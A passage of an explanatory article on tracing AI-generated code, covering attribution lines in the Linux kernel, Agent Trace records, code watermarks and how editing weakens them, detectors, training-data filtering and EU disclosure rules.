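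In October the maintainers agreed to stop requiring even the shorter line, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they suggested putting this in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. The Linux kernel documentation no longer has a section on attribution, though it still requires a person to review AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it.

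This makes little difference to reviewers, who read the email anyway. It matters much more to anyone studying the code later, because a full copy of the repository includes the commit messages but not the cover letters. Researchers would have to search the mailing-list archives and match the emails to commits.

The kernel developers had a point about the purpose of the data, since hardly anyone seems to have used it. In September, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026) noted in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that anybody could have checked this with the Assisted-by lines, but nobody had.

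Some other projects go further and forbid such labels, as Zarzycki found.

### Recording the author of each line

More detailed formats record the origin of individual lines. Cursor's *Agent Trace* is an open specification for recording this consistently across coding tools. According to Morph's *Agent Trace*, a record lists the files an agent changed, the conversations that led to the changes, and the range of lines that came from each conversation. It labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown and can name the model. It also stores a hash of the lines, so a tool can recognize them after they are moved to another file, but renaming a variable changes the hash.

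Agent Trace doesn't prescribe where to store the records. Two tools, *agent-trace CLI* and Git AI's *git-ai*, share them through Git notes, which attach extra information to a commit without changing it. Squashing commits creates a new commit, and the notes stay with the old ones unless a tool copies them. Git doesn't download notes by default. A crawler that saves only files, like the one for The Stack v3, would also miss them.

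Adoption seems early. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) put the format in the consultancy's "Assess" category in April 2026 and reported early interest from teams that need to trace changes. Nobody seems to have counted the public repositories that contain such records. A company can get most of the benefit while keeping its records private, and it has a reason to do so, because the linked conversations may contain passwords or business plans.

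### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the code itself, so it survives squashing commits and copying. Usually, the program that samples from the model uses a secret key before each token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens more likely. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If the lists are equally long, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green, and more than half in watermarked text.

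This method has few choices of token in code because the preceding text often determines the next one. After `def parse_duration(text`, the next token is nearly always a closing parenthesis. The entropy there is low, meaning that the model puts almost all the probability on one option.

Suppose the watermark turns 80% of tokens green wherever the model has a real choice. In a 200-token passage of prose with a choice at every token, about 160 would be green, which practically never happens by chance. In a 200-token program with only 40 real choices, about 32 of those tokens would be green, plus about half of the other 160 by chance, for a total of about 112. A program without a watermark would have at least that many green tokens about 5% of the time.

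A watermark called SWEET therefore marks only high-entropy tokens, as *Code Acrostic* (2025) explains. If the detector counts just the 40 real choices, at least 32 green tokens would occur by chance in only about one in 11,000 programs. But many of a program's real choices are in its comments, which anyone can delete without changing what the program does. *Code Acrostic* reports that removing the comments alone makes SWEET much harder to detect.

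Marking forced tokens as well would damage the code. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.99 and is on the red list, while all the wrong ones are green. If the watermark multiplies the odds of a green token by seven, the chance of an error at that point rises from 1% to almost 7%. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even SWEET reduced the share of MBPP problems a model solved from 50.4% to 42.8%.

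Watermarks can avoid most of this damage by changing the code after the model has written it. MATRIX renames variables and swaps pieces of code for equivalent ones. For example, it might write a loop to represent a 0 and a more compact expression with the same result to represent a 1. The watermark reduced the share of programs that passed their tests by at most 0.14 percentage points, and detection accuracy averaged 99.2%.

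### Renaming, reformatting and rewriting

Ordinary editing can remove some watermarks. Nie and colleagues randomly renamed variables in watermarked code and still detected 96–99% of the MATRIX watermarks, but only 21% of the SWEET ones. A new name may split into a different number of tokens, which disrupts SWEET's count. Running Black, a popular tool that standardizes spacing and line breaks, also defeated SWEET, but 97–100% of the MATRIX watermarks remained detectable.

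Other tests show smaller losses from renaming, partly because they use a different measure. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random marked program a higher score than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) reports that SWEET's AUROC fell by 0.21 after half the variables were renamed, while the paper's own method stayed above 0.93. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) finds that every method it tests gets worse as more variables are renamed, though the best two stay around 0.9.

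Rewriting by another model damages watermarks far more. After GPT-4o rewrote the programs, Nie and colleagues detected only 51–54% of the MATRIX watermarks. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a watermark to survive rewriting, but its AUROC still fell from 0.97 to an average of 0.74 across five rewriting models. For one of those models, the detector found the watermark in 46% of the rewritten programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the unmarked ones.

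Many of these false alarms probably occur because the hidden message has only four bits. RoCoMark counts a program as marked if all four match, which random bits would do 6.25% of the time. Eight bits would match by chance only 0.4% of the time, but short programs have few places to hide them. Zhang and colleagues recovered 91% of the bits in an eight-bit message. If the errors were independent, the whole message would be correct in only 48% of marked programs, even if nobody rewrote the code.

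These studies treat renaming and rewriting as attacks meant to hide where code came from. On GitHub the same changes happen all the time without that intent, as projects run formatters and agents revise one another's code. The damage to watermarks would matter less if every agent added a new one when it rewrote code. But people who run an open-weight model themselves control the sampling and can leave the watermark out.

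A model builder would also need a detector for every company's secret key. If a company published its detector so that anyone could check a file, users could keep editing their code until the detector no longer recognized it.

### What gets past a detector

A classifier doesn't need cooperation from the programmer or the company that made the model, but it usually does worse on material unlike its training examples. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025), the accuracy of the best detector of generated prose fell from 94.8% to 86.1% on text from new subject areas and a model it hadn't seen.

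Code classifiers have the same problem with every new model, and probably with every new language. Models' naming habits differ between Python and Java, so a clue learned from one language can cause a classifier to mislabel code in the other.

Code with mixed authorship is harder still to classify. If a programmer writes a duration parser and a model adds support for decimals, no single label is correct for the function. Models also tend to keep much of the original wording when they revise human code, as Xu and colleagues found, which leaves a classifier with fewer clues.

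Suppose a detector catches a share t of generated code and wrongly flags a share f of human code. If the developer removes everything it flags, the new generated share λ′ is given by

λ′ / (1 − λ′) = λ / (1 − λ) · (1 − t) / (1 − f).

The table applies this to corpora that start with 40% or 90% generated code. The classifiers and the share of generated code with agent marks are hypothetical. The watermark row uses RoCoMark's rates after rewriting and assumes that all models use the watermark.

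| What the developer removes | Generated code caught (t) | Human code flagged (f) | Left from 40% | Left from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with agent marks | 25% | 0% | 33% | 87% |
| Code with a watermark | 46% | 5% | 27% | 83% |
| Code flagged by a weak classifier | 60% | 5% | 22% | 79% |
| Code flagged by a strong classifier | 90% | 5% | 6.6% | 49% |

When 40% of the code is generated, even the weak classifier makes a useful difference. When 90% is generated, the strong one still leaves a training set that is almost half generated, because there is much more generated code for it to miss.

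The formula also shows how filtering affects the style of later models. In the mixture with a constant shift c, the training set settles at an offset of cλ/(1 − λ), so the filter multiplies that offset by (1 − t)/(1 − f). At 90% generated code, the weak classifier would reduce the offset from 9c to 3.8c, and the strong one would reduce it to 0.95c.

This assumes that the detector doesn't judge code by the trait in question. If it recognizes generated code by its many comments, it will also remove human code with many comments. The remaining human code would have fewer comments than people write.

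Filtering makes little sense for older code. If only 2% of a collection is generated, even the strong classifier is wrong about 73% of the files it flags as generated. Developers should filter only the code from periods when a substantial share was generated.

### Preventing collapse with a detector

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos tested whether a detector could protect language models from collapse when nobody labels the origin of the training data. They retrained two small text models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, for nine rounds. In the main experiment, each round's data contained equal amounts of human-written Wikipedia text and text from the latest model.

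They didn't remove the texts that looked generated but sampled them less often. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model wrote a text, the text's chance of selection was proportional to

(1 − q)^b,

where b controls how strongly the detector affects the sample. With b = 1, a text with q = 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.9. With b = 2, it is 81 times as likely. The same text could appear up to ten times.

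Without this weighting, the models got worse over the rounds. Weighting prevented the decline, and the final models' perplexity on human text was 1.5% to 26% lower than without it, depending on the model and the sampling method. The models trained with weighting even did better than models trained only on the human texts.

Well-chosen generated text might be useful, as Drayson and colleagues conclude from that last result, but their weighted samples were 1.5 times as large as the whole mixed pool. The models trained on those samples therefore had about three times as many training examples as the human-only models. A fairer comparison would use samples of equal size.

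They caution that the results may not apply to code generation. Experiments on code have mostly selected programs by whether they compile, pass tests or are accepted by a model, as in the five-round study by Song and colleagues. Nobody seems to have retrained a code model on mixed data weighted by its probable origin.

### What the law requires

European law doesn't require companies to mark generated code. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, and to make sure that others can detect it. But the European Commission (2026) excludes source code from this duty in its guidelines of 20 July 2026. The exclusion covers programming, query and configuration languages, among others, as well as comments that form an integral part of the code.

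The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, so it doesn't cover content that people aren't meant to interpret or act on. That description fits source code poorly, because programmers read it every day, and fits comments even less well, because computers ignore them.

The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty may still cover some of the text around code. A chatbot's explanation of why a parser misreads "1.5h" seems to count as ordinary text under the guidelines, even though the corrected parser below it is exempt. An agent's pull request description might count too. The guidelines only give the Commission's interpretation,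 and a court could disagree.

A related disclosure rule applies to copyright registration in the United States. Copyright Office guidance quoted by LPAR tells people registering a partly generated work to claim only the parts that humans wrote. The blog argues that without Assisted-by lines, nobody will be able to identify the human parts of the Linux kernel, and its licence will become unenforceable in the US. That seems exaggerated, since dated archives can show which parts of the kernel existed before code models. But for a project started in 2026, good records of authorship could be worth having for copyright reasons alone.

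### Exclude, down-weight or test

A developer who could identify all generated code still wouldn't know which of it was good, so leaving it all out of the training data could remove good code. Suppose models wrote 40% of the duration parsers in a corpus, and 80% of those parse "1.5h" correctly, compared with 70% of the parsers people wrote. The table compares removing all the generated parsers with removing all the parsers that fail a test for "1.5h".

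| Training set | Generated share | Parsers that misread "1.5h" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40% | 26% |
| Without generated parsers | 0% | 30% |
| Without parsers that fail the test | 43% | 0% |

Removing the generated code makes the training set less correct. Testing removes all the errors but slightly increases the generated share, because the models' parsers pass more often than the human-written ones. Neither filter can replace the other, and testing would increase the generated share further if the models were better.

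Excluding generated code would also leave a model with few examples of current practice when models write most new software, because much of the code for recently released libraries would then come from agents. A strict detector would exclude code by human programmers who write like a model, perhaps because they learned to program with one.

Tests alone aren't enough either. A test for "1.5h" can't show that nine out of ten parsers now use the same search pattern, or that a small library has lost its users to custom code. Both changes can continue while every program passes its tests. Tests also cover only part of public code, because many repositories have no tests or no longer build.

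It therefore makes sense to use both, testing all code regardless of origin and then giving less weight to the generated code that passes. In the example, if each generated parser that passes the test counts a third as much as a human one, the generated share falls from 43% to 20%, and the wrong parsers stay excluded. Unlike excluding generated code, down-weighting it also keeps some generated examples of new libraries, and a human file mislabeled as generated loses only part of its influence.

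How much to reduce the weight depends on the goal. A developer who wants a model to pass programming tests may have little reason to reduce it, given the results with deliberately generated exercises. The case for reducing it is stronger if the model should also reflect the range of ways people write software. No experiment on code has yet compared exclusion, down-weighting and testing on the same data.

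### Measuring the generated share with imperfect labels

Developers who rely entirely on tests still need labels to find out λ, since a test result doesn't show who wrote the code. Fortunately, a detector can be too weak to clean a corpus and still good enough to measure it. At a generated share of 40%, the weak classifier above flags 60% of the generated code and 5% of the human code, or 27% of the total. The correction that Daniotti and colleagues used then gives

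(0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.40.

This is exactly the right answer, although removing the flagged files would have left a corpus that was still 22% generated.

The estimate is accurate only if the two error rates are, and measuring them requires code of known origin. Old snapshots can supply human-written examples, but not in today's style. Commits marked as agent-written can supply generated examples, but only where users leave the marks on, and people may have written some of the lines in those commits.

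Companies that run coding assistants could better detect generated code by comparing crawled files with their own logs of what their models wrote. Even then, they would miss the output of other companies' models and of models that people run themselves.

Some questions about the loop don't require labels. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) detects feedback by switching a system's predictions back and forth and checking whether the incoming data change with them. The method worked on simulated data, with false alarms in up to 20% of the runs without feedback. A company could alternate its model's suggestions in a similar way to test whether they influence public code, but this wouldn't measure how much of that code models had written.

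Researchers could best measure a classifier's error rates on today's code with a sample of current projects in which programmers record the origin of each line as they write it, including the lines they write without a model. Even a few hundred such projects would be enough to measure these rates and update them as styles change. The Linux kernel's Assisted-by lines could have supplied some of the examples of generated code, but the project no longer requires contributors to add them.
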